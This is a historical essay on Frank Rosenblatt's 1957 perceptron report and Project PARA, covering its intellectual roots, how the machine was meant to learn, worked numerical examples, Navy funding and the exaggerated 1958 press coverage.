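# Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 Perceptron Report and Project PARA

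## Before 1957: brain models, computers and a psychologist at a military laboratory

In January 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a 28-year-old psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (CAL) in Buffalo, New York, wrote a technical report proposing a machine that would learn to recognize patterns. He called it a perceptron, his name for a whole family of networks that learn to classify what they sense and are made of simple units loosely resembling nerve cells. CAL named the work Project PARA, for Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton, and from July 1957 the US Office of Naval Research was its main sponsor. Simulations on a digital computer followed, then a working machine, the Mark I. In *Perceptron*, their biography of Rosenblatt, Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) trace today's deep neural networks directly back to his invention.

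In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, his long account of the whole program, Rosenblatt (1961) called his model neuron a direct descendant of the one that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. He credited his general outlook to the theories of Donald Hebb and Friedrich Hayek and to the experiments of Karl Lashley.

### The McCulloch-Pitts neuron

McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a young logician, treated the nerve cell as a switch. At each tick of an imaginary clock the cell either fires or stays silent. Signals reach it from other cells over connections of two kinds, excitatory and inhibitory. The cell has a threshold, a whole number usually written θ, and it fires at the next tick if at least θ of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is. With 1 for an active input and 0 for a silent one, the rule for a cell with n excitatory inputs is:

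output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ and no inhibitory input is active; otherwise output = 0.

A cell with three excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 fires when its inputs are 1, 0 and 1, because they add up to 2. It does not fire when they are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to only 1. It also stays silent when all three are active but one inhibitory input is active too, because in this model a single inhibitory signal overrides any amount of excitation. Such cells can do logic. A cell with two excitatory inputs computes AND if its threshold is 2 (it fires only if both inputs are active) and OR if its threshold is 1. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such cells can represent any logical proposition. The mathematician John von Neumann summed up their result by saying that a suitable net exists for any behavior that one can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words.

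None of this gives the net a way to learn. McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions, among them that a cell's threshold does not depend on its previous activity and that the structure of the net does not change with time. Suppose the AND cell receives a thousand examples whose correct answers follow OR. It still computes AND on the next one, because the rules provide no way to lower its threshold from 2 to 1, and an engineer has to make the change. The net can store a past event only by keeping impulses running round a closed loop of cells, and Rosenblatt pointed out that a period of total inactivity destroys that kind of memory.

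Rosenblatt accepted the theorems and granted that one can always build a McCulloch-Pitts net that reproduces the behavior of a system with memory, so long as activity in the net never dies out. He objected to how theorists used this result. They picked a psychological function, designed a circuit to compute it and then looked for resemblances to the brain. Nobody had a full enough description of any species' behavior to start from. The circuits often needed more neurons than a real nervous system contains, and in some, one wrong connection would have made the whole circuit fail. Rosenblatt preferred to specify only the statistics of the wiring, leave the individual connections to chance and study what the resulting networks had in common.

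That history is partisan, because Rosenblatt wrote it after he had a rival method to defend. The anatomical evidence only partly supported him. The fine structure of nerve tissue did look random, but experiments had also found some surprisingly precise wiring. Rosenblatt conceded that the brain must use a mixture of random and precise connections, in proportions nobody yet knew.

### Connections that change: Hebb and Hayek

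Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, proposed a mechanism for learning in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). In his theory, when a stimulus repeatedly makes a group of neurons fire together, the neurons become linked, until activity in part of the group is enough to set off the whole. He called such a group a cell assembly. Once it has formed, a pattern sufficiently like the original stimulus will trigger it, and its firing corresponds to an elementary idea or percept. One neuron can belong to several assemblies. The assemblies form without anyone designing them in advance, which made the theory attractive to someone who thought the brain's wiring was largely random.

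In this proposal, Hebb disagreed with Gestalt psychologists, who held that people see a simple figure such as a square directly as a whole, without having to learn to. Hebb thought people learn to see the square by way of its parts. Dobson and Mosteirin note that two of the three members of Rosenblatt's thesis committee at Cornell, Robert MacLeod and Julian Hochberg, worked in the Gestalt tradition. Rosenblatt nevertheless agreed with Hebb on this point.

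If each brain wires itself differently, according to chance and experience, then two people recognize the same square with different circuits. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that Hebb had therefore shown, unintentionally, that nobody could ever predict behavior from a detailed model of the brain's circuits. Rosenblatt replied with an analogy to statistical mechanics, in which physicists predict the behavior of a gas very well without following individual molecules. His reply works only if large random networks behave alike, which someone still had to prove mathematically.

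Hayek, better known as an economist, reached a similar position in *The Sensory Order* (1952). In Smith's account of the argument (*The Connectionist Mind*, 1997), stimuli that tend to occur together build up dense connections between the nerve fibers that carry them. What a sensation is like then depends on where its fiber sits in the network, not on the physical character of the stimulus or any property of the nerve impulse. Two neurons that share most of their connections occupy similar positions, so similarity is a matter of how far connections overlap. Hayek also rejected the idea that the mind keeps a storehouse of memories. Rosenblatt's theory, which rests on similar patterns activating overlapping sets of cells, includes ideas close to both Hayek's view of similarity and his view of memory.

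Hebb's and Hayek's theories lacked precision. In *The Perceptron*, an article for *Psychological Review*, Rosenblatt (1958) called their work the most suggestive for his purposes, but he thought it better to read theorists of this kind for hints about what to investigate than for finished theories. It was often hard to tell whether the systems they described would work.

A group at IBM under Nathaniel Rochester tested Hebb's cell assembly theory by simulating nets of neurons on an IBM 704, a large scientific computer. *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (Rochester, Holland and colleagues, 1956) reports that cell assemblies formed, grew and broke up in a net that began with no organization. The group also demonstrated a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did not yet act as the theory required, and the group proposed changes to both the theory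 and the simulation. Part of the difficulty lay in Hebb's starting point. Milner (1957), a McGill psychologist whose ideas the IBM group had also tested, observed that Hebb had tried to rely only on known or highly probable properties of neurons, found them inadequate and then added ad hoc mechanisms.

According to Dobson and Mosteirin, Rosenblatt described the IBM results as ambiguous. By 1961 he was calling them "inconclusive", and he added that they were of little use in judging Hebb's original theory. This seems fair, because Rochester's programmers had to supply much of the detail that Hebb had left out. When the assemblies did not work as expected, the cause could have been Hebb's idea or IBM's additions.

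Rosenblatt credited Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark with the first successful computer simulation of learning in a randomly connected network, in 1954, three years before his perceptron report. He thought the mechanism they used to explain generalization was essentially the same as the one in simple perceptrons.

### The problem of perceptual generalization

Rosenblatt began with the problem of memory. Lashley had concluded from his work on the cerebral cortex that most parts of it can stand in for one another, and that memory traces are spread through the tissue. Rosenblatt wanted to find a mechanism that would explain this. He soon decided that he could not explain how a brain stores things without asking what it stores, so his question about memory became one about perception as well.

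In the *Psychological Review* article, Rosenblatt described two views of how the brain stores information. In the first, the brain keeps coded images of what it has sensed, much as a photographer keeps negatives, and recognizes a new stimulus by comparing it with them. Rosenblatt held the second view, which he took from British empiricism. In this view, the brain may never record an image at all; instead, experience creates new pathways, and a later stimulus of the same sort follows them to the appropriate response, with no separate act of comparison.

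Rosenblatt distrusted stored images mainly because of a difficulty he called perceptual generalization in CAL's magazine *Research Trends* (Rosenblatt, 1958). A person who has seen a limited sample of forms from some class can recognize other members of the class, including ones whose exact image has never fallen on the eye before. A machine could do this by matching each new image against a library if every square appeared in the same position, at the same angle and at the same size, but real squares vary in all three.

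On a grid of 20 by 20 points, the library would need 2,870 upright squares, counting every size from a single point to the full grid, and many more tilted ones. Comparing shapes is a bigger problem than storing them. Two squares of 5 by 5 points, side by side, have no points in common, but a disc 5 points across, put in place of the first square, covers 21 of the same 25 points. A machine that measures likeness by counting shared points will therefore group the first square with the disc instead of with the second square.

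One remedy is to shift, turn and scale every image to a standard form before the comparison. Pitts and McCulloch had designed a network that normalized the size and position of an image and then checked it against stored quantities. Rosenblatt considered such systems extremely cumbersome and did not see how they would handle things that have no fixed shape to standardize, such as an ocean wave, or a man who may be standing or sitting and wearing anything. The same problem arises when a machine has to recognize speech.

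Rosenblatt's alternative rested on the strong assumption that similarity itself is learned. To a system with no experience, two squares chosen at random would look no more alike than a square and a circle. He admitted that the evidence could not settle the question, since infants cannot report what they see. He adopted the assumption anyway and set out to build a machine that would start without any notion of "square" and acquire one from examples.

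### Rosenblatt's training

Rosenblatt's formal education had little to do with building machines. He studied at Cornell from 1946 to 1956 and received a bachelor's degree in social psychology in 1950, according to *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (Nagy, 2011), a talk by one of his former doctoral students. In the early 1950s he researched schizophrenia as a fellow of the US Public Health Service, and during this work he became interested in measurement and data analysis.

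These became the subject of his doctoral thesis, which he defended in February 1956. It introduced a statistic, the k-coefficient, for estimating how a large set of variables bears on a group of others at once. The standard method, multiple correlation, became unmanageable with many variables because the work grew roughly with the cube of their number. Rosenblatt's example in the thesis was that if five variables took 1,000 steps of calculation, twenty would take 64,000. Dobson and Mosteirin recount that he tested the technique on questionnaires about family background and personality, which he sent to 300 Cornell undergraduates. He got 201 back, at a cost of three dollars each.

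Rosenblatt built a computer to process the answers. The Electronic Profile Analyzing Computer, or EPAC, stood in the psychology department's building. Its only job was to read the questionnaires in pairs and compute a value called D² for each pair. General-purpose computers at Cornell and CAL then used these values to calculate the k-coefficients. Rosenblatt modeled some of EPAC's main components on those of ENIAC, the pioneering electronic computer of 1945, and called his machine an "idiot brain". By Dobson and Mosteirin's own account, EPAC could neither learn nor recognize a pattern, so they are generous in seeing it as a significant step toward machines that model neurons. Rosenblatt got most of his training in electronics and computer design from working on EPAC, and such training was very unusual for a psychologist in 1956.

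Rosenblatt's first publication, in 1955, was a paper on what a pilot sees while landing an aircraft. He wrote it with James J. Gibson, a leading psychologist of visual perception, and the mathematician Paul Olum, and the US Air Force paid for the research. They developed a mathematical model of motion perspective, the way the visual field changes as the observer moves through space. A graduate student who later worked with Gibson and Rosenblatt remembered that Rosenblatt had come upon the other two at a blackboard and helped. The paper is about the geometry of movement, not recognition, so it is at most a loose forerunner of the perceptron. But it shows that Rosenblatt was treating vision as a mathematical problem, with military funding, before the perceptron existed.

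While working on his thesis, Rosenblatt grew convinced that most of psychology would lack sound theory until scientists better understood the biophysics of memory and cognition, according to the biographical note published with his article in *Research Trends*. He turned increasingly to physiology and to mathematical models of the brain.

### The laboratory in Buffalo

CAL was an odd place to pursue such interests. It had belonged to the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, and during the Second World War it carried out aeronautical research and built aircraft for the US military. Cornell University took it over in 1946, although the laboratory was in Buffalo, about 150 miles from the campus in Ithaca. Most of its income came from military contracts, chiefly with the Air Force and the Navy. According to Dobson and Mosteirin, the laboratory presented itself in the postwar decade as a resource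 for Cold War research, especially on visual surveillance and air superiority.

Rosenblatt joined the staff as a research psychologist around 1955, before he had finished his doctorate. Part of his work was designing information-processing and weapon-control systems. CAL offered experience of military contracting and, by 1957, an IBM 704 like the one Rochester's group had used, which a psychology department could not. It also let him work on his own project. By the middle of 1956, within months of his thesis defense, CAL was running an internal research program that applied probability theory to memory and perception, and Rosenblatt's report of January 1957 came out of that program.

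## The January 1957 report: how the machine was meant to learn

CAL issued the document as Report 85-460-1, under the title *The Perceptron: A Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton (Project PARA)*. Nobody had yet built a perceptron or simulated one on a computer, and Rosenblatt was making the case for building one. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), he argued that a working model would show that the design was practical and serve as a research tool for studying the principles behind it.

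### Sensing without a coder

In 1957, a person had to turn pictures of squares and circles into numbers before a digital computer could sort them. On the first page of the report, which Dobson and Mosteirin quote, Rosenblatt proposed a machine that would form concepts directly from the light, sound and temperature of its surroundings, without "the intervention of a human agent" to code the information. A photoperceptron would take in patterns of light, and a phonoperceptron would take in sounds. He thought electroperceptrons and radioperceptrons might also be possible, each with its own sensors.

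The photoperceptron had to learn to give the same output signal for every pattern of light in a class. According to Chauvet, the class could be arbitrary. The trainer could choose squares, for example, or all figures in the left half of the field, because the design favored neither.

Rosenblatt's example was a machine with two signal lights, Light 1 for "square" and Light 2 for "circle". The trainer shows it a large set of squares of different sizes in different places and holds Light 1 on the whole time. Rosenblatt called this "forcing" the response. The trainer then shows a similar set of circles while holding Light 2 on. After that, the trainer leaves the lights alone and shows the machine any square or circle, perhaps one it has not been shown before. Rosenblatt expected it to turn on the appropriate light, "with a high probability of being correct". The machine would still need a person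 who knew which examples were squares, but that person would teach it instead of writing code for it.

The machine would work by probability instead of deterministic rules and would get its reliability from statistical measurements on large populations of elements. Chauvet takes both principles from the January report. His other quotations need more care because he conflates the report with the April 1957 funding proposal. He also presents a sentence about "selective recall" as a summary of experimental results, although Rosenblatt had no machine to experiment on at the time.

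These passages mostly describe the machine from the outside. Dobson and Mosteirin write that the original design also had a circuit of three kinds of units and a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, but they cite no page of the 1957 report for either. Rosenblatt set out the circuit in detail in his 1958 *Psychological Review* article, which he described as mainly an adaptation of "the first full report on the program", a CAL document later than the 1957 report. The rules about units, feedback and memory can therefore be dated firmly only to 1958, although he may well have worked some of them out earlier.

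### From light to response

In the 1958 circuit, light falls on a retina of sensory units, or S-units. Each is either on or off. Behind them are the association units, or A-units, and each A-unit receives signals from a number of S-units scattered at random over the retina. Some of these connections are excitatory and count as +1 when their S-unit is on. Others are inhibitory and count as −1. If e excitatory and i inhibitory connections are active, the A-unit fires when

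e − i ≥ θ,

where θ is its threshold. An A-unit with a threshold of 2 fires if three excitatory connections and one inhibitory connection are active, since 3 − 1 = 2. The one inhibitory signal would have silenced a McCulloch-Pitts neuron.

The A-units send signals to the response units, or R-units, which would control the lights. Each R-unit receives signals from its own large, randomly chosen group of A-units, called its source set. When a pattern appears, some A-units in every source set fire, and for a moment no R-unit is active. The R-unit that receives the strongest total signal then wins out over the others, helped by feedback. An active R-unit inhibits all the A-units outside its source set, which cuts off signals to the other R-units.

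Rosenblatt also considered having each R-unit excite its own source set instead of inhibiting the others. He thought this was more anatomically plausible, because the R-units might lie in the same part of the cortex as their source sets. But he used inhibition for most of his analysis because it made the mathematics easier.

### Value, forcing and reinforcement

The circuit described so far cannot learn. Rosenblatt gave each A-unit an adjustable strength, called its value. An active A-unit with a high value contributes more to the total signal than one with a low value. He did not specify what value was physically. It could be the size of a unit's impulses, their frequency, their delay or the probability that they get through. The machine's memory consists entirely of these values, so it stores no picture of a square.

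Values change through reinforcement, which in the simplest case means that active A-units gain value. If nobody trains the machine, its first response to a given pattern is a matter of chance. But the A-units that were active during that response gain value, so the machine learns only to the extent that it will tend to repeat the same chance response to that pattern.

With forcing, the trainer chooses the response instead of leaving it to chance. While the trainer holds Response 1 on, the response's feedback silences the A-units outside its source set. The A-units in the source set that respond to the square on the retina stay active and gain value, so they send a stronger signal to Response 1 the next time the square appears.

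Rosenblatt compared three rules for the gains:

- In the alpha system, an active unit gains a fixed amount for every impulse and keeps it indefinitely.
- In the beta system, each source set gains value at a constant rate, and its units share the gain in proportion to their activity.
- In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive units in the same source set, so the set's total value stays constant. If 2 units out of 10 are active and gain 1 each, the other 8 lose a quarter each.

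He found systems in which cells compete for a limited supply of metabolic materials the most interesting.

Rosenblatt also allowed for negative reinforcement, which reduces value. He wrote that if an experimenter can control positive and negative reinforcement from outside, they become "essentially equivalent to 'reward' and 'punishment'". Dobson and Mosteirin quote this line just after the square-and-circle passage of 1957, but their endnote traces it to the 1958 article. They liken both forcing and reinforcement to operant conditioning, in which an animal acts and then receives a reward or a punishment. The comparison fits reward and punishment better than forcing, because a trainer who forces a response does not wait for the machine to act. The trainer supplies the answer with the example, much as programmers now supply labels with training data.

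### A small worked example

The following machine is a simplified illustration, not one of Rosenblatt's. It has eight A-units. Units a1 to a4 form the source set for Response 1 ("square"), and units b1 to b4 form the source set for Response 0 ("circle"). All values start at zero. During training, only the active units in the forced response's source set gain value, 1 each.

A square activates units 1 and 2 of each set, and the trainer forces Response 1, so a1 and a2 rise to 1. A circle then activates units 2 and 4 of each set, and the trainer forces Response 0, so b2 and b4 rise to 1. All the other values are still zero. In a test, the machine gives the response whose source set has the higher total value across its active units.

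| Test pattern | Active units in each set | Score for "square" | Score for "circle" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first square | 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Right |
| The circle | 2 and 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Right |
| A new square | 1 and 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Right |
| Another new square | 3 and 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Wrong |

The machine recognizes the new square with units 1 and 3 because that square shares unit 1 with the training square. It misclassifies the new square with units 3 and 4, which shares no units with the training square but shares unit 4 with the circle.

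More training helps only up to a point. If the trainer shows the misread square and forces Response 1, a3 and a4 also rise to 1, and the machine now gets that square right by 2 to 1, but the circle ties at 2 to 2. The trainer has reinforced "square" twice and "circle" once, and the alpha rule gives a general advantage to the response with more reinforcement. In the gamma system, neither source set can build up a higher total than the other in this way.

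### Overlap and large numbers

Most of the theory depends on two quantities, which Rosenblatt called Pₐ and P꜀. Pₐ is the expected proportion of A-units that a pattern activates. P꜀ is the probability that an A-unit that responds to one pattern will also respond to another, and it measures the kind of overlap that determined the outcome of the worked example.

For a large retina, Pₐ follows from the wiring statistics alone. Let each A-unit have x excitatory and y inhibitory connections, and let a pattern cover a proportion r of the retina. Each connection then has a chance r of being active, and

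Pₐ = the sum of C(x, e) rᵉ(1 − r)ˣ⁻ᵉ × C(y, i) rⁱ(1 − r)ʸ⁻ⁱ over all e and i for which e − i ≥ θ.

Here C(x, e) is the number of ways to choose e connections out of x. If each A-unit has three excitatory connections and one inhibitory connection, and a pattern covers a fifth of the retina, about 41 percent of the A-units fire at a threshold of 1 and only about 8 percent at a threshold of 2. A designer can therefore control how much of the network responds without deciding where any single connection goes.

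A larger network is more reliable because chance differences between units tend to average out. Suppose that an A-unit has a 6 percent chance of responding to both an old square and a new one, and a 4 percent chance of responding to both an old circle and the new square. The machine is trained once on each old shape, under the simple rule of the worked example. With 100 units in each source set, the new square scores about 6 for "square" and 4 for "circle". This lead of 2 is smaller than the typical chance variation in the difference, about 3, so many machines of this size would get the square wrong. With 10,000 units in each set, the scores are about 600 and 400 and the typical variation is only about 31, so the right answer is almost certain.

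The central idea of statistical separability is that similar patterns tend to activate overlapping sets of randomly connected A-units. In a large enough network, even a modest difference in overlap produces a reliable difference in total signal.

Large numbers cannot help, however, if there is no difference in overlap. When random connections run straight from the retina to the A-units, patterns that cover much the same points activate much the same units. A disc will therefore share more active units with a square in the same place than a second square elsewhere will. Training on many squares in many places helps, since a new square will then overlap some of the old ones, but it will also overlap some of the old circles. The machine can succeed only if squares share more active units, on average, with other squares than with circles. That margin could be very small for figures of every size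 scattered over the whole retina. In January 1957, Rosenblatt expected the machine to succeed at this task but had no measurements to support that expectation.

By 1958 Rosenblatt had acknowledged part of the problem. He wrote that a system with direct connections judges similarity by overlapping areas instead of outlines, which puts it at a disadvantage in many discrimination experiments, though he still found its capability "quite impressive". His fuller design had an extra layer of A-units between the retina and the association area. Each unit in this layer received most of its signals from a cluster of neighboring points, which helped the machine detect contours.

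### Why probability and not logic

Symbolic logic describes a net one cell at a time. For example, a formula might specify that cell 17 fires when cells 3 and 9 are active and cell 12 is silent. To write such formulas for a randomly wired machine, someone would have to trace every connection, and the result would apply only to that machine. With probability theory, someone can make predictions from just the general plan, which includes the number of connections each unit has, its threshold and the size of the pattern. These predictions apply to every machine built to the same plan.

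Rosenblatt thought that students of the brain were in the same position. He argued in *Research Trends* that they knew only the gross statistical organization of the nervous system, and that its exact wiring diagram "may never be obtained". Recent work on random processes had given them new mathematical tools for this situation. Von Neumann and the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby had already studied how imperfect nets with many random connections could work reliably, but Rosenblatt thought symbolic logic and Boolean algebra were poorly suited to such questions.

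He also believed that no refinement of the logical models could account for biological intelligence. One fault he listed was their lack of equipotentiality, the interchangeability of brain parts that Lashley had reported. A statistical machine has something like this property, because no single unit is essential. If the machine with 10,000 units in each source set loses a random tenth of them, its scores fall from about 600 and 400 to about 540 and 360, and it still gives the right answer.

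Rosenblatt's approach lacks the certainty of a logical design, which produces the right output every time if it is correct and all its parts work. His theory predicts how machines of a certain type will perform on average, and a particular machine may do worse.

### Two common mistakes

The perceptron idea of January 1957 covered a whole family of machines. In the preface to the book edition of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) explained that he had intended "perceptron" as a generic name for a variety of theoretical nerve nets, and he complained that it tended to suggest a specific piece of hardware. Some later accounts describe his first perceptron as a single neuron. *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), a review that checks such statements against the original works, corrects this to a network of 1,000 neurons, though even that figure is too definite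 for the 1957 idea.

The mathematics makes the mistake easy to understand. The connections from the retina to the A-units never change, so the machine learns only by changing the values. With two responses, it adds up the signals on each side and checks which total is larger. A single unit with adjustable weights and a threshold can make the same decision. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, studied learning in such a single-threshold device, which corresponds to the part of the perceptron that learns and leaves out the hundreds or thousands of units that feed it.

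Dobson and Mosteirin make the other mistake when they write that the theory of statistical separability "has now become known as the perceptron convergence theorem". They also say Rosenblatt's initial proposal included a procedure that would always reach a solution if one was possible. In the January report, Rosenblatt claimed only a high probability of being correct. Statistical separability explains why a large random network can be expected to tell classes apart. The later convergence theorem is about error correction, a training method that changes values only when the machine answers wrongly. It guarantees that this method will find a correct set of values in a finite number of steps, if one exists.

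The small machine with eight A-units shows why the difference between forcing and error correction matters. After training on two squares and a circle, it was left with a tie on the circle. If the trainer keeps forcing the same three examples equally often, all the nonzero values grow together and the tie never breaks. Yet the machine would classify all three correctly if a1 and a3 had a value of 2, b2 and b4 had a value of 1, and the others were zero. The correct response would then win by 2 to 1 on each square and by 2 to 0 on the circle. The theorem guarantees that error correction will find values that work for these three examples, but it doesn't guarantee that forcing will.

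## Navy money and public promises, 1957 to 1958

In January 1957 Rosenblatt had a design and a theory but no machine. Within eighteen months he had Navy funding and a working simulation, and newspapers across the United States had covered his work.

### From an internal program to a Navy contract

The perceptron began as an internal program at CAL. Rosenblatt wrote in *Research Trends* that the program had been running for over a year when the Office of Naval Research (ONR) began to support it in July 1957. His January report therefore came about six months before the Navy's money.

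After the report but before the contract, Rosenblatt wrote a proposal, dated April 3, 1957, which Dobson and Mosteirin quote. He asked CAL to set up a new research program to design, build and evaluate "an electronic brain model, the photoperceptron". The pilot project would take eighteen months. The model would learn responses to ordinary visual patterns, and he expected it to recognize complex ones far more efficiently than existing computers could.

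The proposal's relation to the January report is less clear. Dobson and Mosteirin describe the report as a case for additional funding and the proposal as the plan for what became Project PARA, but the report's title already included that name. Most likely Rosenblatt argued for the idea in January and asked in April for a fixed period in which to build a machine. The passages they quote do not show whether he reworked one text into the other, or whether the Navy saw either before it agreed to pay.

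ONR's Information Systems Branch supported the work at CAL under contract Nonr-2381(00). A second contract, with Cornell University, supported a program in Ithaca from September 1959. According to press reports that Dobson and Mosteirin cite, ONR would spend $40,000 on the perceptron in 1958 and planned to spend $100,000 in 1959. The *New York Times* gave $100,000 as the cost of the first machine, so the newspapers may have used the same figure for two different things. By comparison, the IBM 704 on which Rosenblatt demonstrated his idea in 1958 cost $2 million.

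### What the sponsor wanted

In the April proposal, Rosenblatt wrote that devices of this kind should "ultimately" be capable of concept formation, language translation, problem solving through inductive logic, and the "collocation of military intelligence", which presumably meant bringing scattered pieces of information together. He did not promise that the pilot model would do any of this.

Dobson and Mosteirin put more weight on reconnaissance. Military analysts had to search aerial photographs by eye, and the Defense Department wanted to automate this slow work. They write that sorting such images was among the original problems the perceptron was funded to solve. This is plausible, since a machine that recognized a shape wherever it appeared would have been very useful to the analysts. But the passage they quote from the April proposal contains nothing about photographs, and the perceptron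 study of photointerpretation they cite dates from 1960. Rosenblatt mentioned types of aircraft in *Research Trends* only as one example of what a perceptron might learn to distinguish, along with letters of the alphabet and human profiles.

Rosenblatt's contact at ONR was Marshall Yovits, whom Dobson and Mosteirin call his collaborator as well as his funder. Yovits disliked loose talk about mechanical brains and preferred to call the perceptron a self-organizing system, a term he had borrowed from two researchers at Lincoln Laboratory and later used to name a series of ONR conferences. So at least one Navy official was interested in a general kind of machine, not just a tool for a particular military task. Marvin Denicoff, a research manager at ONR, later said that ONR, rather than the Defense Department's much richer Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), funded the perceptron because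 the work was unlikely to produce usable technology soon. ARPA did not exist until 1958, so this can explain only why the project stayed with ONR, not why ONR took it on.

Newspapers gave the project a more urgent purpose. In July 1958 the *Daily Boston Globe* reported that the Navy was well on the way to an electronic robot that could think, and that such devices might be important to "the defense of the Western World". Herbert Nichols wrote in the *Christian Science Monitor* that the perceptron might someday help American leaders counter Soviet advances quickly, in "whatever new channels of discovery the USSR may explore". The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch helps to explain the tone of these stories, but the Navy had made its decision three months earlier.

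Dobson and Mosteirin conclude that the Defense Department's priorities did more than any other force to make the invention of the perceptron possible. This is truer of the hardware than of the idea. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt recalled that when he proposed the first model, he was mainly concerned with how living things store memories. The subject of CAL's internal program supports his account.

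Dobson and Mosteirin also argue that Rosenblatt first presented the perceptron, especially to funders and reporters, as a general-purpose pattern recognizer, and moved toward calling it a brain model after critics attacked it. He may well have shifted his emphasis, but he was already calling it a brain model in the April proposal, where he had every reason to stress practical uses. He probably saw no conflict between modeling the brain and building useful machines. A correct theory of how a brain recognizes a man in any posture would also help an engineer build a machine that recognizes an aircraft at any angle. Dobson and Mosteirin find no sign that military funding bothered him at first, although he later campaigned against the Vietnam War.

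### The demonstration of July 7, 1958

ONR introduced the perceptron to the national press on July 7, 1958, at the US Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. Dobson and Mosteirin give the year as 1959, a slip, since they also write that Rosenblatt produced the demonstration in 1958. The *New York Times* published its story on July 8, 1958, and Sejnowski (2020) reproduces the opening in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*.

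The reporters saw a simulation, because nobody had yet built a perceptron. Rosenblatt ran it on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704. CAL had begun such simulations in the fall of 1957. The computer went through the connections and A-units one at a time, calculated the signals that a physical network would have transmitted, and then calculated the response. In the demonstration, the simulated perceptron had to learn to distinguish punched cards with squares on the left from cards with squares on the right.

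Newspapers gave different figures for how quickly it learned. The *New York Times*, using a report from the news agency UPI, wrote that the computer learned to tell right from left after fifty attempts. Nichols reported that it saw about 100 squares, placed at random within one half of the field or the other. It then associated one group with "left" and the other with "right", and was 97 percent consistent over 100 trials. He wrote that it had learned the difference after only 30 or 40 examples. The two reporters may have been describing different runs, or one may have rounded.

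Guessing would have been right about half the time, so 97 percent is clear evidence of learning. It is weaker evidence of generalization, because Nichols did not make clear whether the 100 trials used new squares or ones the machine had already seen. He also did not say whether an operator had forced the correct response during training, so "consistency" could equally describe a machine that sorted the cards into two groups by itself.

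The task was also easy for a perceptron. On a field of 20 by 20 points, for example, a square wholly in the left half can cover only the 200 points on that side, and a square in the right half only the other 200. Squares on opposite sides therefore never share a point, while squares on the same side often do, so on average the overlap in active A-units will strongly favor the correct answer. Rosenblatt's example in the January report used squares and circles of every size all over the field, so position would not help to tell them apart.

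Later writers have sometimes described these events as if the hardware were already finished. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* applies a *New York Times* headline of July 13, 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", to the Mark I, a room-size machine with 400 light sensors that did not yet exist at the time.

### Who promised what

The *New York Times* story opened by describing the computer on show as the "embryo" of a machine that the Navy expected to walk, talk, see, write, make copies of itself and "be conscious of its existence". Other predictions in the story came from Rosenblatt, and some had no named source. The table compares these predictions with what he wrote under his own name that summer.

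| Prediction | In the *New York Times* | Rosenblatt in *Research Trends* |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | The Navy expected it | No mention |
| Reading | The Navy expected it of the first machine, in about a year | Possible "in principle" |
| Translating speech | A prediction about later perceptrons, with no named source | One stage beyond what then seemed attainable |
| Reproducing itself and being conscious | The Navy expected it; Rosenblatt called it possible in principle | No mention |
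| Exploring space | Rosenblatt said that perceptrons might go to the planets | A possible use, as a "robot passenger" |

The line about reproduction and consciousness became the most famous of the affair, and Rosenblatt was at least partly responsible for it. He told reporters that one could in principle build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. The opening sentence of the UPI story turned this into something the Navy expected. A Navy official may have said so, or the reporter may have shortened Rosenblatt's remark and dropped its qualification. The prediction that the machine would walk is harder to trace to him, since the perceptron he had described produced only signals.

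Headline writers went further. In 1961 Rosenblatt complained that the popular press had handled the announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", citing a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". The journal *Science* was not much more restrained. It ran the headline "Human Brains Replaced?", as quoted in *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (Alwis, 2023).

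Rosenblatt shares the blame with the press for exaggerated claims about the perceptron. In the first paragraph of his article in *Research Trends*, he used the phrase "without any human training or control" to describe a machine whose birth he said people were about to witness. One reporter used the same phrase in calling the perceptron the first nonbiological system able to perceive and identify things in this way. Dobson and Mosteirin say the reporter was mistaken, but the phrase almost certainly came from Rosenblatt or CAL.

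### Bold claims and cautions in *Research Trends*

Rosenblatt had a mathematical argument for this claim. He admitted that the perceptrons he analyzed first, which he called Class C, could not form meaningful classes by themselves. Without a trainer, such a machine ends up giving the same response to every stimulus. He then proved a theorem about a modified type, Class C′, in which the value of each A-unit also decays at a rate proportional to that value.

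Suppose that an A-unit gains 10 units of value in every period, while decay removes a tenth of the value it already has. Starting from zero, its value rises to 10, then 19, then 27.1, and levels off toward 100, where the gain and the loss are equal. Without decay, it would keep rising by 10 every period. In a Class C′ perceptron, values therefore settle at levels that depend on the signals each unit receives and on its activity. According to the theorem, such a machine can be expected to divide the stimuli of any environment into classes without human help, and these classes will tend to reflect real similarities.

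Rosenblatt had little support beyond the theorem. Simulations had tested his predictions about how Class C machines end up, but for Class C′ he reported only that a similar program was in operation. He nevertheless wrote that the perceptron was the first system to have "proved capable of spontaneous organization" of its environment. Every perceptron at the time was a program running on a digital computer, yet he also wrote that no digital computer could approach the perceptron in speed and flexibility.

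Rosenblatt's claims about trained perceptrons were more measured. For a machine with 100 A-units in each source set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, he predicted from theory a 92 percent chance of responding correctly to a shape it had seen before and an 85 percent chance for a new one. A larger machine would do better.

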